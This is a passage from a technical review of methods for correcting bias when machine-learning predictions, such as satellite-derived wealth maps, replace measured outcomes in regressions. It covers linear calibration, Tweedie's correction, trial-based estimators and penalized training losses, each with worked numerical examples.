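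This advantage depends on the prediction model having inputs that add information beyond the variables in the regression. When Song and colleagues predicted housing prices from only the three variables in their regression, cross-prediction gave intervals at least as wide as those from the labelled data alone.

The model behind the African wealth map was trained on DHS clusters, so a researcher who corrects an aid study with those clusters would be using the same data twice. The researcher would need newer surveys, or predictions for each cluster from a model trained without it. Leaving out single clusters may not be enough, because a model trained on a village five kilometres away already reflects much of the same local information. When observations are clustered, Escanciano and Puerta-Cuartas form folds from whole groups of related units and treat the number of groups as the sample size.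 For a map, those groups would be districts or larger blocks of land.

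## Correcting predictions without labels from the study population

A researcher who surveys some of the study villages can estimate the bias in the naive slope and subtract it. Many users of a wealth map can't do this because they have only the map's values and perhaps figures on its accuracy elsewhere. They can still correct the slope if they assume that errors in the study villages follow the same pattern as errors in places with surveys. The three corrections below also assume, at least in their basic versions, that the error is non-differential, meaning that equally wealthy villages get the same average prediction with or without the project.

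### Why corrections for a mismeasured regressor don't help

Statisticians have studied measurement error for decades, but mostly in the regressor. Their standard corrections do little for a predicted outcome.

Regression calibration replaces a mismeasured regressor with its expected true value. *Issues in Implementing Regression Calibration Analyses* (Boe, Shaw and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with potassium intake and high blood pressure. People report their diets inaccurately, so the researcher uses urine tests from a subsample to fit a model that predicts true intake from reported intake, age, sex and other variables. The prediction then replaces reported intake in the regression. The prediction's remaining error is Berkson error, which is harmless in a regressor.

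Regression calibration replaces each measurement with its expected true value, which a model that minimizes squared error has already done for the outcome. If Ŷ equals E[Y | Z], then E[Y | Ŷ] is Ŷ, so regression calibration changes nothing and the slope stays attenuated. Regression calibration can even create attenuation where there was none. Suppose the outcome is wealth, measured in a survey with classical error, and true wealth has a variance of 400 and the error a variance of 100. The naive slope is unbiased, but regression calibration multiplies each measurement's deviation from the mean by 400/500, and therefore multiplies the slope by 0.8. Biostatisticians have developed other versions for mismeasured outcomes, and *Regression calibration for time-to-event outcomes* extends these to the time until a cancer progresses.

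In simulation-extrapolation, the researcher adds further noise to the regressor and records how the slope changes. If the error variance is a quarter of Var(X), the slope is 0.8β. Adding the same amount of noise again gives 0.67β, and adding it once more gives 0.57β. The researcher fits a curve through these slopes and extends it back to zero noise, where it should reach β. As *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains, this requires only an assumption about the error variance. But when the researcher adds random noise to a predicted outcome, the slope stays at kβ however much is added, so the extrapolation also gives kβ.

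A second measurement with independent errors can serve as an instrument for a mismeasured regressor. *Regressions with Berkson errors in covariates* (2013) extends this approach to Berkson error and suggests using another outcome that depends on the true regressor as the instrument. But an instrument for the regressor does not remove error in the outcome. If that error is non-differential, the instrumental-variable estimate is kβ, the same as the naive slope.

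### Linear calibration

Medical researchers correct a mismeasured outcome more directly, by estimating how the measurement depends on the true value and reversing that relation. *Measurement error in continuous endpoints in randomised trials* (Nab, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a trial in which iron supplements raised pregnant women's haemoglobin by 6.9 grams per litre. If a cheaper blood test read 5% too high for everyone, the estimated effect would be 7.2. Researchers could find the factor of 1.05 by comparing the two tests in people outside the trial, then divide the estimate by it to recover 6.9.

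Pettersson and colleagues apply the same idea to wealth maps under the name linear calibration correction. They assume

E[Ŷ | Y, X] = kY + m

This combines two assumptions. X does not appear on the right, so the error is non-differential, and the average prediction rises with true wealth along a straight line. The correction has three steps:

1. In a calibration sample, regress Ŷ on Y to estimate k and m.
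2. Replace each prediction in the study with (Ŷ − m) / k.
3. Regress the result on X.

The intercept m does not affect the slope, so this is equivalent to dividing the naive slope by k. The regression in step 1 has to be of Ŷ on Y, because regressing Y on Ŷ gives a slope of about 1 for any well-fitted model.

The corrected slope has a standard error of approximately

√[ (SE of naive slope / k)² + (corrected slope · SE of k / k)² ]

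The naive slope from 1,000 villages is 3.75, with a standard error of 1.10. If 200 calibration villages give a k of 0.75 with a standard error of 0.03, the corrected slope is 5, with a standard error of 1.48. Uncertainty about k adds little to this standard error, but it does not shrink as the map covers more villages. With 100,000 villages, it would account for most of the corrected slope's variance. If k is imprecise, the confidence interval should be asymmetric, and Nab and colleagues describe Fieller's method and a bootstrap for this case.

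Dividing by a known k scales the slope and its standard error by the same factor, so the t-statistic stays the same. Linear calibration therefore corrects the confidence interval but does not increase the power to detect an effect.

If equally wealthy villages get different predictions depending on the project, the correction magnifies the gap. With α for this gap, as before, and k for the slope of Ŷ on Y among villages with the same X, the corrected slope is

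β + α / k

A gap of 1 point adds 1.3 points to the estimate if k is 0.75, but 6.7 points if k is 0.15, which could occur in a panel study. In a simulation of the iron trial by Nab and colleagues, only the women taking iron had the test that read 5% too high, and the estimated effect rose from 6.9 to 13.3. The increase was this large because the 5% error applied to these women's entire haemoglobin level, not just to the difference between the groups. Correcting such an error requires a calibration sample that includes people on each treatment.

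The calibration regression used to estimate k must also have the same controls and fixed effects as the main regression, so a panel study needs calibration places surveyed at least twice. In the earlier examples, a map with an overall k of about 0.75 shrank a 5-point effect to 2.5 points in a regression with controls and to 0.75 points in a panel regression. Dividing by the overall k gives only 3.3 and 1.0. Boe and colleagues found that a mismatch matters in regression calibration too. When they predicted potassium intake partly from supplement use but left supplement use out of the health regression, the odds ratio for high blood pressure moved from 0.76 to 0.90, much closer to no association.

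Noise in the calibration surveys also makes k too low, but this is a smaller problem. If 5% of the variance of surveyed wealth is noise, a true k of 0.79 is estimated as 0.75, and every corrected effect is 5% too large.

### Tweedie's correction

Predictions may not follow a straight line. If wealth has one peak for rural villages and another for towns, a model tends to pull its predictions toward the nearer peak and not toward the overall mean. Pettersson and colleagues propose a second method that adapts to the shape of the distribution. It starts from a strong form of Berkson error:

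Y = Ŷ + e

where e is normally distributed with variance σ² and independent of Ŷ. The density of true wealth, p_Y, is then the density of predicted wealth, p, blurred by normal noise. A result known as Tweedie's formula gives the average underlying value at each noisy value. Here Ŷ is the underlying value and Y the noisy one, so

E[Ŷ | Y = y] = y + σ² · d/dy log p_Y(y)

The derivative is the slope of the log density, which is negative above a peak, where the density falls, and positive below it. The average prediction is therefore lower than the truth above a peak and higher than the truth below it, so the formula describes shrinkage toward the nearest peak.

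A downstream researcher doesn't know p_Y, because true wealth is missing. But blurring a density and then taking its slope gives the same result as taking the slope first and then blurring. It follows that

d/dy log p_Y(y) = E[ d/dŷ log p(Ŷ) | Y = y ]

Substituting this into Tweedie's formula and solving for y gives

y = E[ Ŷ − σ² · d/dŷ log p(Ŷ) | Y = y ]

The corrected prediction is the expression inside the brackets:

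Ỹ = Ŷ − σ² · d/dŷ log p(Ŷ)

At every level of true wealth, the average of Ỹ equals that level. If the error is also non-differential, a regression of Ỹ on X gives β. The researcher needs only σ, which the mapmakers can publish, and an estimate of the density of the predictions, such as a smoothed histogram.

The sign is easy to get wrong. In their 2025 preprint, Pettersson and colleagues modeled the prediction as the scaled-down true value plus noise and got a plus sign, which would pull predictions further toward the peaks. The published version uses the Berkson model and the minus sign.

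If predictions are normally distributed with mean μ and variance γ², the slope of the log density is −(Ŷ − μ) / γ², so

Ỹ = μ + (1 + σ²/γ²) · (Ŷ − μ)

Under Berkson error, Var(Y) is γ² + σ² and R² is γ² / (γ² + σ²). The factor 1 + σ²/γ² is therefore 1/R², and the method reduces to linear calibration with k = R². With a wealth variance of 400 and an R² of 0.75, γ² is 300 and σ² is 100. The correction increases deviations from the mean by a third, which raises a naive slope of 3.75 to 5.

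With other distributions, the two methods can disagree. Suppose that above a wealth of 40, the density of villages falls by about 5% with each extra point, so the log density has a constant slope of −0.05. Tweedie's correction then adds 100 × 0.05 = 5 points to every prediction in this range, which leaves the difference between any two groups of villages within it unchanged. Linear calibration would increase that difference by a third. If the assumptions about e hold, Tweedie's correction is right, because shrinkage in such a range lowers all predictions by the same amount.

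Neither method makes predictions for single villages more accurate. In the normal example, the corrected values have a variance of 533, compared with 400 for true wealth, because the correction also magnifies the noise. The corrected values are suitable for comparing group averages, where that noise cancels out.

### Tests on simulated data and surveyed villages

Pettersson and colleagues first tested the corrections on simulated data in which a background variable affected both the chance of treatment and the outcome. A neural network with random weights turned each outcome into a list of 100 numbers, used in place of the image, and a second network learned to predict the outcome from them, with an R² of about 0.5. They repeated this for 51 true treatment effects between −2 and 2, estimated each effect after weighting for the background variable, and regressed the estimates on the true effects.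 A slope of 1 means no attenuation. The Ratledge loss in the table is a training method that penalizes bias within fifths of the outcome distribution.

| Method | Slope | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.535 | 0.48 |
| Ratledge loss | 0.641 | 0.37 |
| Linear calibration | 1.008 | 0.05 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.995 | 0.04 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% labelled | 0.985 | 0.19 |

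The naive slope is close to R², as the theory predicts. The 95% intervals for linear calibration, Tweedie's correction and prediction-powered inference all include 1. But the simulated image depended only on the outcome, so the error is non-differential by construction. The simulation confirms that the corrections work when their main assumption holds, but it does not test that assumption.

Pettersson and colleagues ran a harder test on survey data. They randomly divided about 69,000 DHS clusters in Africa into five parts, trained a network on three, calibrated on the fourth and tested on the fifth, rotating the parts. The models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and an average k of 0.79. Training with the Ratledge loss raised k to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

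They then averaged wealth over administrative regions roughly the size of counties. Regressing predicted averages on surveyed averages gave a slope of 0.83. Tweedie's correction raised the slope to 0.90 and reduced the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99. The slope for all regions is probably lower partly because some surveyed averages rest on few clusters, and noise in those averages flattens the slope.

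The preprint's last test used World Bank and Chinese aid projects. For each funder and sector, such as Chinese transport projects, it compared villages in regions that had a project three to eight years before the survey with villages from the same surveys in other regions. Each comparison has two estimates of the difference, one from surveyed wealth and one from predicted wealth. The preprint lists 29 of these comparisons, five of which appear below. The last column applies linear calibration, which divides the naive estimate by 0.79.

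| Projects | Surveyed | Naive | Tweedie | Naive / 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, communications | 0.50 | 1.60 | 0.84 | 2.0 |
| World Bank, health | 3.75 | 4.05 | 4.11 | 5.1 |
| World Bank, education | 7.33 | 7.77 | 7.79 | 9.8 |
| China, transport and storage | 20.16 | 18.79 | 19.19 | 23.8 |
| China, other multisector | 26.74 | 25.06 | 25.93 | 31.7 |

The figures that Pettersson and colleagues report as correlations, 0.958 for the naive estimates and 0.998 for Tweedie's correction, are slopes. Regressing the 29 naive estimates on the surveyed ones gives a slope of 0.958, while their correlation is 0.992. The naive estimates therefore kept about 96% of the surveyed differences, even though k was 0.79.

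Dividing by 0.79 would raise the slope to about 1.21, make all 29 estimates too large, and increase their average error from 0.69 to about 3 points. The paper concludes that both corrections bring the aid estimates into line with the surveys, but for linear calibration this is hard to reconcile with its figures.

Survey noise cannot explain the overshoot. To do so, it would have to make up about 18% of the variance of surveyed wealth, which implies a standard error of 8 points for a cluster average. With 20 to 30 households per cluster, the standard deviation of wealth within a single village would have to be about 40 points on a 100-point scale.

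Differential error is the more likely explanation. With a k of 0.79 and a surveyed difference of 20 points, a naive estimate of 19.2 implies an α of about 3.4, meaning that the model predicted a village in a project region to be about 3.4 points wealthier than an equally wealthy village elsewhere. This would happen if the model could tell from the images what kind of region a village was in, because it would then pull its prediction toward the average for that kind of region rather than the average for Africa. In the extreme case, where X can be determined exactly from the images, the naive slope equals β and any rescaling adds bias. The random split may have contributed, since most test villages had neighbours in the training data from which the network could learn regional wealth.

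The surveyed differences also don't measure the effects of aid, because Pettersson and colleagues took simple differences between places. Gaps of 20 points probably reflect donors' choice of places more than the results of their projects. Maps capture such lasting differences better than they capture recent changes, so a naive slope of 0.958 here does not guarantee that a map preserves 96% of a causal effect. When Pettersson and colleagues adjusted for country, survey year and urban status, Tweedie's correction again removed the attenuation, but it reduced the total error only in comparisons with more than 200 treated clusters. They suspect that the correction adds too much variance in smaller comparisons.

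Tweedie's correction avoided the overshoot because it changed the predictions only slightly. In the normal case, an R² of about 0.75 implies an expansion of roughly a third, but the slope rose by only 4%. The size of the correction depends on σ, which Pettersson and colleagues estimated from errors on the training villages. Those errors are smaller than errors in new places. When they used errors from held-out villages, the correction overshot as training continued, which they attribute to overfitting. After a single pass through the training data, either value of σ gave nearly unbiased estimates, although the predictions were less accurate.

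Pettersson and colleagues therefore recommend estimating σ on the training data. In theory, however, the correction should use the size of the errors in the new places where the predictions are made. The smaller σ may have worked mainly because the naive estimates needed almost no correction. If a study's errors were non-differential with a k of 0.79, a 5-point effect would appear as 3.95, and a 4% expansion would raise it only to 4.1. They also warn that the correction can fail if errors vary in size between places or if the relation between images and wealth changes, and they advise rechecking calibration afterwards.

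### Combining a trial with labelled units from elsewhere

Rambachan and colleagues model the satellite image as a result of the outcome, since burning a field darkens the soil that the satellite records. They assume that this relationship is stable, meaning that fields with the same outcome, treatment and background characteristics produce the same distribution of images in the trial and in a labelled sample from elsewhere. The labelled sample can have a different burning rate and a different treatment effect.

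A model's predictions carry over less easily between populations. In the earlier example, 80% of villages of the first type and 20% of the second are poor, and half of all villages in the labelled sample are poor. The first type then makes up 80% of poor villages and 20% of the others. If those shares also hold in a study region where only 20% of villages are poor, 32% of villages there are of the first type, and just half of those are poor. The old predictions of 0.8 and 0.2 average 39%, almost twice the true poverty rate. Boe and colleagues similarly warn that a regression calibration equation from an outside study applies only if the true exposure and the covariates have the same joint distribution in that study's population and the new one.

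With a yes-or-no outcome and no covariates, the method needs any numerical summary h(Z) of the images. If the treatment is random and affects the images only through the outcome, then

β = ( E[h(Z) | X = 1] − E[h(Z) | X = 0] ) / ( E[h(Z) | Y = 1] − E[h(Z) | Y = 0] )

The numerator comes from the trial and the denominator from the labelled sample. For example, suppose h(Z) averages 0.7 for unburned fields and 0.3 for burned ones. Preventing burning on 1% of fields then raises the trial average by 0.01 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.004. If the average is 0.06 higher with the treatment, the treatment must have prevented burning on 15% of fields.

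Some familiar corrections are special cases. If h(Z) is a classifier's yes-or-no label, the denominator is the misclassification factor, 1 − a₀ − a₁. If h(Z) is a predicted probability, the denominator is the slope of Ŷ on Y, and the method is linear calibration. In the poverty example the denominator is 0.36, which is also the R² of the predictions in the labelled sample.

The method can handle a direct effect of the treatment on the images if the labelled sample includes both treated and untreated units with each outcome. The researcher calculates the averages of h(Z) separately by treatment and solves for the share of yes outcomes in each trial group. The treatment need not be random in the labelled sample. If the labelled sample lacks such units, the researcher can still bound the error. For example, if the treatment could directly shift the average of h(Z) by up to 0.02 and the denominator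 is 0.4, the estimate could be off by up to 5 percentage points.

Any summary with a nonzero denominator gives the same answer in a large enough sample, but some give far more precise estimates. Rambachan and colleagues derive the most efficient summary, which combines image-based predictions of the outcome, the treatment and whether a unit belongs to the trial. They train the three prediction models on one part of the data, apply the formula to the rest and swap the parts. The confidence intervals remain valid even if all three models are misspecified. A denominator near zero makes the estimate unreliable, as a weak instrument does, so they recommend testing for it. They also provide a formal test that compares the estimates from different summaries.

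Wealth on a 100-point scale is harder to handle. Rambachan and colleagues suggest dividing a continuous outcome into bins and estimating how the treatment changes the share of units in each. Wider bins are easier to tell apart in the images but hide changes within them, so the confidence interval has to allow for the remaining error.

### Results from two Indian trials

In simulations based on forest cover in Uganda and village poverty in India, Rambachan and colleagues found that naive 95% intervals covered the true effect as little as 25% of the time for Uganda and 0% for India. Intervals from their own method had close to the right coverage. The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions by design, as in the simulation by Pettersson and colleagues.

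A trial in Andhra Pradesh allowed a comparison with measured outcomes. The state introduced biometric payment cards for welfare programmes early in 111 randomly chosen subdistricts and later in others. Rambachan and colleagues set aside the poverty data for these 111 subdistricts and for the 44 that received the cards last, and used night lights and satellite image features instead. They kept the poverty data for 136 subdistricts that received the cards between these two groups and for villages outside the study, so no village with a known outcome had received the cards early. The table gives the estimated effects of early cards on the share of villages meeting each definition of poverty, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

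| Definition of poverty | With satellite data | With all outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter for consumption | −5.3 (4.4) | −7.5 (4.5) |
| Only low-income households | −2.6 (2.2) | −2.4 (1.5) |
| Only low- and middle-income households | −4.5 (3.6) | −4.0 (2.7) |

The estimates are close, but the benchmark is imprecise. For consumption, the two differ by 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the data cannot rule out that the satellite method missed the whole effect. The two columns also share the outcomes from the 136 subdistricts, which makes agreement more likely. With the measured outcomes, Rambachan and colleagues could check whether equally poor villages looked the same with and without early cards. They found no significant difference for the two income measures and a small difference for consumption, with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05.

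The other application is the trial that paid farmers in Punjab not to burn their crop residue. In the naive comparison of predicted outcomes, offering a contract raised the share of unburned fields by 7.5 percentage points. The corrected estimate was 14.2 points, implying that the naive method missed 47% of the effect. But its standard error was 7.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 29. A simpler summary of the same images gave 19.3 points, and the difference between the two estimates was not significant (p = 0.19).

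The labels in this study may miss some burning, because surveyors could not time their visits to each farmer's schedule and a visit revealed burning only in the preceding days. If some burned fields were labelled unburned, the two labelled groups would look too similar, making the denominator too small and the corrected effect too large.

### When the signal comes before the outcome

Dividing by k is wrong if the signal lies between the treatment and the outcome. Medical researchers call such a signal a surrogate. Suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure. Patients with high blood pressure have a 4% risk of a stroke and other patients have a 1% risk. The drug reduces the share of patients with high blood pressure from 50% to 20%. The average predicted risk then falls from 2.5% to 1.6%, and this drop of 0.9 percentage points is the drug's true effect.

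Here E[Y | signal] is the right quantity to average, because treatment does not change the risk of stroke at each level of blood pressure. This holds even though blood pressure predicts individual strokes very poorly, with an R² of about 0.009 among untreated patients. Dividing by this R² would give an absurd effect of 98 percentage points. Rambachan and colleagues point out that the naive method is the standard formula for surrogates, and that it attenuates effects when researchers apply it to signals that the outcome causes.

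An image of a village shows features that mostly result from wealth, such as better roofs and more cars, and features that help produce it, such as roads, irrigation canals and fertile soil. The naive slope of 3.75 would be correct if a project affected wealth entirely through features that the map uses as surrogates, but would need correcting to 5 if the map responded only to the resulting wealth. The map's R² is 0.75 in both cases, so a researcher can't use it to choose which slope to report. Both slopes may be wrong for a project that builds roads and also changes what families can afford.

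## Training the model so that its errors do not bias the regression

The corrections in the previous section adjust the predictions of a finished model. A team that trains its own model can change the training objective instead. Minimizing the mean squared error alone leaves predictions shrunk toward the mean and does little to remove errors related to the regressor. The team can therefore add a penalty for the errors it wants to avoid:

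loss = mean squared error + λ · penalty

The team chooses the weight λ. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it usually trades some accuracy for a smaller penalty.

### Penalizing the average error in each fifth of the outcome

Ratledge and colleagues designed a penalty against shrinkage. They divided surveyed wealth into fifths. Shrunken predictions are too high on average in the poorest fifth and too low in the richest, so the penalty is the largest squared average error in any fifth:

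penalty = max over j of (average ν in fifth j)²

Suppose the average errors, from the poorest fifth to the richest, are 6, 2, 0, −2 and −5 points. The penalty is the largest squared average error, 6² = 36. If training brings the first error down to 4, the richest fifth has the largest error and the penalty becomes (−5)² = 25.

A network adjusts its weights after each small batch of training examples, so the penalty has to use the average errors within a batch. Ratledge and colleagues raised the batch size to 90 to get about 18 villages per fifth. If errors within a fifth have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average over 18 villages still has a standard error of 2.4 points, so the penalty partly reflects chance.

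Choosing λ in the usual way, by picking the most accurate model, would always give λ = 0. Ratledge and colleagues instead regressed predicted wealth on surveyed wealth for values of λ up to 7.5 and chose 5, which gave the slope closest to 1.

A model can reach a slope of 1 without extracting more information from the images. The slope k is the correlation between predicted and true wealth times the ratio of their standard deviations, so with a correlation of 0.87 (a squared correlation of 0.75), k is 1 only if the standard deviation of the predictions is 1.15 times that of the true values. R² then falls to 2 − 1/0.75 = 0.67. Dividing an ordinary model's predictions by k, as in linear calibration, has the same effect. The R² of 0.67 to 0.70 that Pettersson and colleagues got with this loss is therefore little better than rescaling would have given.

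The penalty does not involve X. Like the corrections in the previous section, it therefore relies on non-differential error.

### Electricity access in Uganda

Ratledge and colleagues developed the loss to study whether the electricity grid made Ugandan villages wealthier. In their 2021 preprint, they trained a network on surveys of 641,621 households in 27,174 African villages and neighbourhoods. They used it to predict wealth for each year from 2006 to 2016 in places in Uganda that the DHS had surveyed at least once. The 76 treated places lay within 2 kilometres of power lines built in 2011 or 2012, and the 888 control places still had no grid access in 2016.

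The government did not choose the places at random, so Ratledge and colleagues had to estimate how wealthy the treated places would have been without the grid. Their main method, matrix completion, arranges the predictions in a table with one row per place and one column per year. It removes the treated places' entries for the years after the grid arrived and fills the gaps using patterns in the rest of the table, penalizing complicated ones. The estimated effect is the average difference between the removed values and the filled-in ones. A version of synthetic control, which predicts the missing values from weighted combinations of the other values, gave similar results.

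The wealth index has a standard deviation of 1 across African households. The estimated effects in 2016 were:

| Training loss and places | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| With penalty, surveyed places | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.37 |
| With penalty, 3,444 villages across Uganda | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean squared error only, surveyed places | 0.13 | −0.04 to 0.24 |

The first estimate is large, since predicted wealth in Uganda rose by an average of only 0.19 over the decade. Without the penalty, the estimate is about 40% smaller and not statistically significant.

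Removing shrinkage could explain why the estimate is larger, but not why the effect became significant. The networks' squared correlations with surveyed wealth ranged from just over 0.6 to 0.69. If the ordinary network's k was in that range, dividing its estimate of 0.13 by k gives 0.19 to 0.22. The same division would have widened its interval from 0.28 to at least 0.4, but the penalized network's interval is only 0.29 wide.

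The main estimate changed little when Ratledge and colleagues counted places within 3 or 4 kilometres of a line as treated, or when they left all Ugandan surveys out of training. They also tested whether wealth trends differed before the grid arrived, using predictions from many training runs. The test rejected equal trends in 4% of runs when the training data included Ugandan surveys, close to the 5% expected by chance, and in 16% when the surveys were left out.

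The most useful check on prediction error used only surveyed wealth. The simplest version compared average changes in treated and control places across survey years. It gave a similar estimate, but the interval was wide and included zero. A second version used surveys in nearby villages to fill in missing years and gave an effect of similar size and significance.

The penalty may not have removed all the shrinkage that affects the estimate. Ratledge and colleagues set λ by comparing wealth across places, but their estimate depends on changes within places, which images usually capture less well. Their derivation assumes the same slope for both. If predicted changes were still shrunken, the true effect would be larger than 0.22. If the power lines came with new roads or buildings that the network associated with wealth, the true effect could be smaller.

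### Forcing the slope to equal 1

For linear models, Lee and Chen replace the penalty with an exact constraint. Their outcome-calibrated regression minimizes the squared error among all models for which a regression of the fitted values on the observed outcomes has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The slope condition is

Cov(Ŷ, Y) = Var(Y)

or, equivalently, zero covariance between the error and the outcome. Both conditions are linear in the model's weights w, so Lee and Chen write them as Aw = c and obtain a closed form:

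w_calibrated = w_OLS − K · (A · w_OLS − c)

K = (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Aᵀ · [A(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Aᵀ]⁻¹

Z is the matrix of model inputs, and w_OLS is the vector of ordinary least-squares weights. The bracketed term in the first line measures how far these weights are from satisfying the conditions. K converts that gap into the change in weights that satisfies the conditions while altering the fitted values least.

The formula simplifies if all variables are measured from their means. The slope condition becomes YᵀZw = YᵀY, so A is YᵀZ and (ZᵀZ)⁻¹Aᵀ is w_OLS itself. The adjustment is then a multiple of the least-squares weights, and the multiple that satisfies the constraint gives

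w_calibrated = w_OLS / R²

Outcome-calibrated regression is therefore linear calibration with k = R², measured on the training data. It also divides the mean squared error by R², as Lee and Chen's simulations confirm. The table shows their averages for samples of 500:

| Inputs | Noise (standard deviation) | Variance of Y | Slope, least squares | Squared error, least squares | Squared error, calibrated |
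|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.84 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.25 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 3.01 |

In the last row, the calibrated predictions have a squared error twice the variance of Y, so predicting the average of Y for every unit would be more accurate. The same is true whenever R² is below 0.5. The extra error need not bias a regression, but it makes the coefficient less precise.

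Lee and Chen also regressed the fitted values on an outside variable whose true coefficient was 0.5. Least-squares predictions gave average estimates between 0.002 and 0.013, and calibrated predictions gave averages between 0.26 and 0.66. The intervals from the calibrated predictions contained the true value in 95 to 99% of data sets, but the individual estimates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.3, so many of them had the wrong sign.

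This test provides little evidence about predictions for new units. The least-squares averages match 0.5 times the number of inputs divided by the number of observations, as expected if the inputs contain no information about Y and the model fits only chance patterns. In that case, R² is between about 0.004 and 0.025, and calibration multiplies the predictions by roughly 40 to 250. The calibrated estimates still average about 0.5 because each unit's own outcome influenced its fitted value. For new units, predictions from such inputs would be unrelated to Y, and the expected coefficient would be zero with or without calibration.

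Lee and Chen's standard errors for the weights are also too small because they treat A and c as fixed, although both contain the observed outcomes. With a single input, the constraint completely determines the weight, so the formula gives a standard error of zero.

### Penalizing errors related to the regressor

The bias in the naive slope is Cov(ν, X) / Var(X), so Gordon and colleagues penalize that covariance directly:

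loss = mean squared error + λ · |Cov(X, ν)|

(The draft has a minus sign before the penalty, which would reward the covariance.) The method needs the value of X for every labelled training unit. Unlike a penalty on shrinkage, it can remove errors from any source, including those that differ between equally wealthy villages.

The earlier example of a 3-point bias shows why the penalty helps. If half the training villages have the project, removing the bias lowers the mean squared error by only 2.25, out of about 100. The covariance is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, so with λ = 10, removing the bias also lowers the penalty by 7.5. The total improvement is 9.75, more than four times what it would be without the penalty, so training is more likely to remove the bias.

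Gordon and colleagues also describe an adversarial version, which adapts a method from research on algorithmic fairness. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a second model, the adversary, to guess a person's sex from the main model's output. They trained the main model to predict well while making the adversary's guesses worse. For a regression, the regressor takes the place of sex, and each training step has three parts:

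1. The main model predicts the outcomes of labelled units, and the program computes the errors.
2. The program updates the adversary to reduce its own loss.
3. The program updates the main model to reduce its squared error minus λ times the adversary's loss.

In principle, the adversary can be any model that looks for a relation between the errors and X. If it is a linear regression of ν on X with slope b, and the errors average zero, its loss is the average of ν² minus b² · Var(X). The main model's objective is then

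(1 − λ) · (average of ν²) + λ · b² · Var(X)

This rewards small bias, but as λ approaches 1 it stops rewarding accuracy. Above 1 it rewards large errors, as long as they are unrelated to X. Gordon and colleagues warn that too high a weight can produce random predictions. Sanford, Ayers and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery*, an earlier version of the same work, that a coin flip would satisfy the bias constraint. The covariance penalty, by contrast, keeps the full weight on squared error at any λ.

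A fairness criterion may be the wrong target for a model whose predictions will be used in a regression. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues also gave the adversary the true outcome to enforce equality of odds, which is the fairness literature's name for non-differential error. Non-differential error still attenuates the slope.

Their results illustrate the problem. They used census data to predict whether people earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Adversarial training made the error rates nearly equal for women and men, at a cost of 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. But the counts they report imply the following shares of high earners:

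| | True share | Ordinary model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10.9% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| Men | 30.0% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Gap (percentage points) | 19.1 | 17.2 | 10.0 |

A regression of predicted high income on sex would have found 90% of the true gap with the ordinary model and about half of it with the fairer one. The fairer model's two error rates, about 7% and 44%, are the same for men and women, which gives a misclassification factor of 0.49. Gordon and colleagues avoid this shrinkage by requiring zero covariance between the error and X, which is exactly the condition for an unbiased slope.

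The penalty has to match the regression. If the regression includes control variables, the penalty uses X̃, the part of X that the controls do not explain. If the regression uses an instrument, the penalty uses the covariance between the error and the instrument.

### Roads and forest in West Africa

Gordon and colleagues tested the covariance penalty on 20,621 points in West African drylands. Researchers had labelled each point's tree cover by hand from high-resolution images. The model inputs were 24 summaries of a year of coarser satellite readings, such as the median near-infrared brightness. A logistic regression on these inputs could distinguish forest from other land with 75% accuracy.

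The first experiment was the simulation mentioned earlier, in which roads have no effect on forest. It worked as follows:

1. Draw a terrain variable W for each of 20,000 places from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.
2. Give each place a road with probability 1 − W/4 (or zero if W is above 4).
3. Assign each place the tree cover and satellite readings of a randomly chosen labelled point.
4. Where W is above 0, replace the satellite readings with those of a greener point but keep the original tree cover.

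The readings then look too green at every place without a road and at about half of the places with one. A standard model therefore predicts less forest near roads, with a bias of 0.025. According to Gordon and colleagues, a researcher would need more than 2,500 labelled points to have an 80% chance of detecting this bias.

The second experiment used the real satellite readings and regressed forest (yes or no) on the log of distance to the nearest road. The benchmark was the same regression run with all the hand labels. The standard model predicted too much forest close to roads and too little far away, which pushed the slope estimated from its predictions below the benchmark. With the penalty, the average error was close to zero at every distance.

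They compared these models with several corrections that later sections explain, including predict-then-debias, a version of prediction-powered inference (PPI) tuned for precision. To allow for training uncertainty, they retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples. In the main comparisons, each method had 10,000 labelled points for training.

| Method | Simulation (true effect zero) | Real data |
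|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no correction | Significant negative effect | Biased |
| PostPI | Biased | Less biased than the standard model |
| Multiple imputation | Centred on zero | Less biased than the standard model |
| PPI and predict-then-debias | Centred on zero, most precise | Close to the benchmark |
| Model with penalty | Centred on zero, less precise | Close to the benchmark, most precise |

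The penalized model did worse in the simulation because the satellite readings contained no information about W, so the model could balance its errors only by predicting some places less accurately. Sanford and colleagues found that when there were few labels, its estimates varied much more than those of the simple bias correction. In the real data, the readings probably reflected some of the conditions that caused the errors, such as dryness, so the model could adjust for them. Even in these data, predict-then-debias was about as precise.

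These experiments favour any method that relies on labels, because the labelled points and the study points came from the same population. They don't show how well a penalized model works in a region where it had no training data.

### Accuracy, stability and the need for further correction

In the real-data experiment, raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 1 quickly removed the bias for both a logistic regression and a neural network. The logistic regression's squared error tended to rise, but the network's fell. Gordon and colleagues suggest that the penalty reduced overfitting, as other restrictions on large networks do. They recommend choosing the weight by cross-fitting, which measures both accuracy and bias on labelled units that the model did not train on. This is particularly important for a large network, because if it memorizes its training labels, its training errors are close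 to zero and the penalty has almost nothing to correct.

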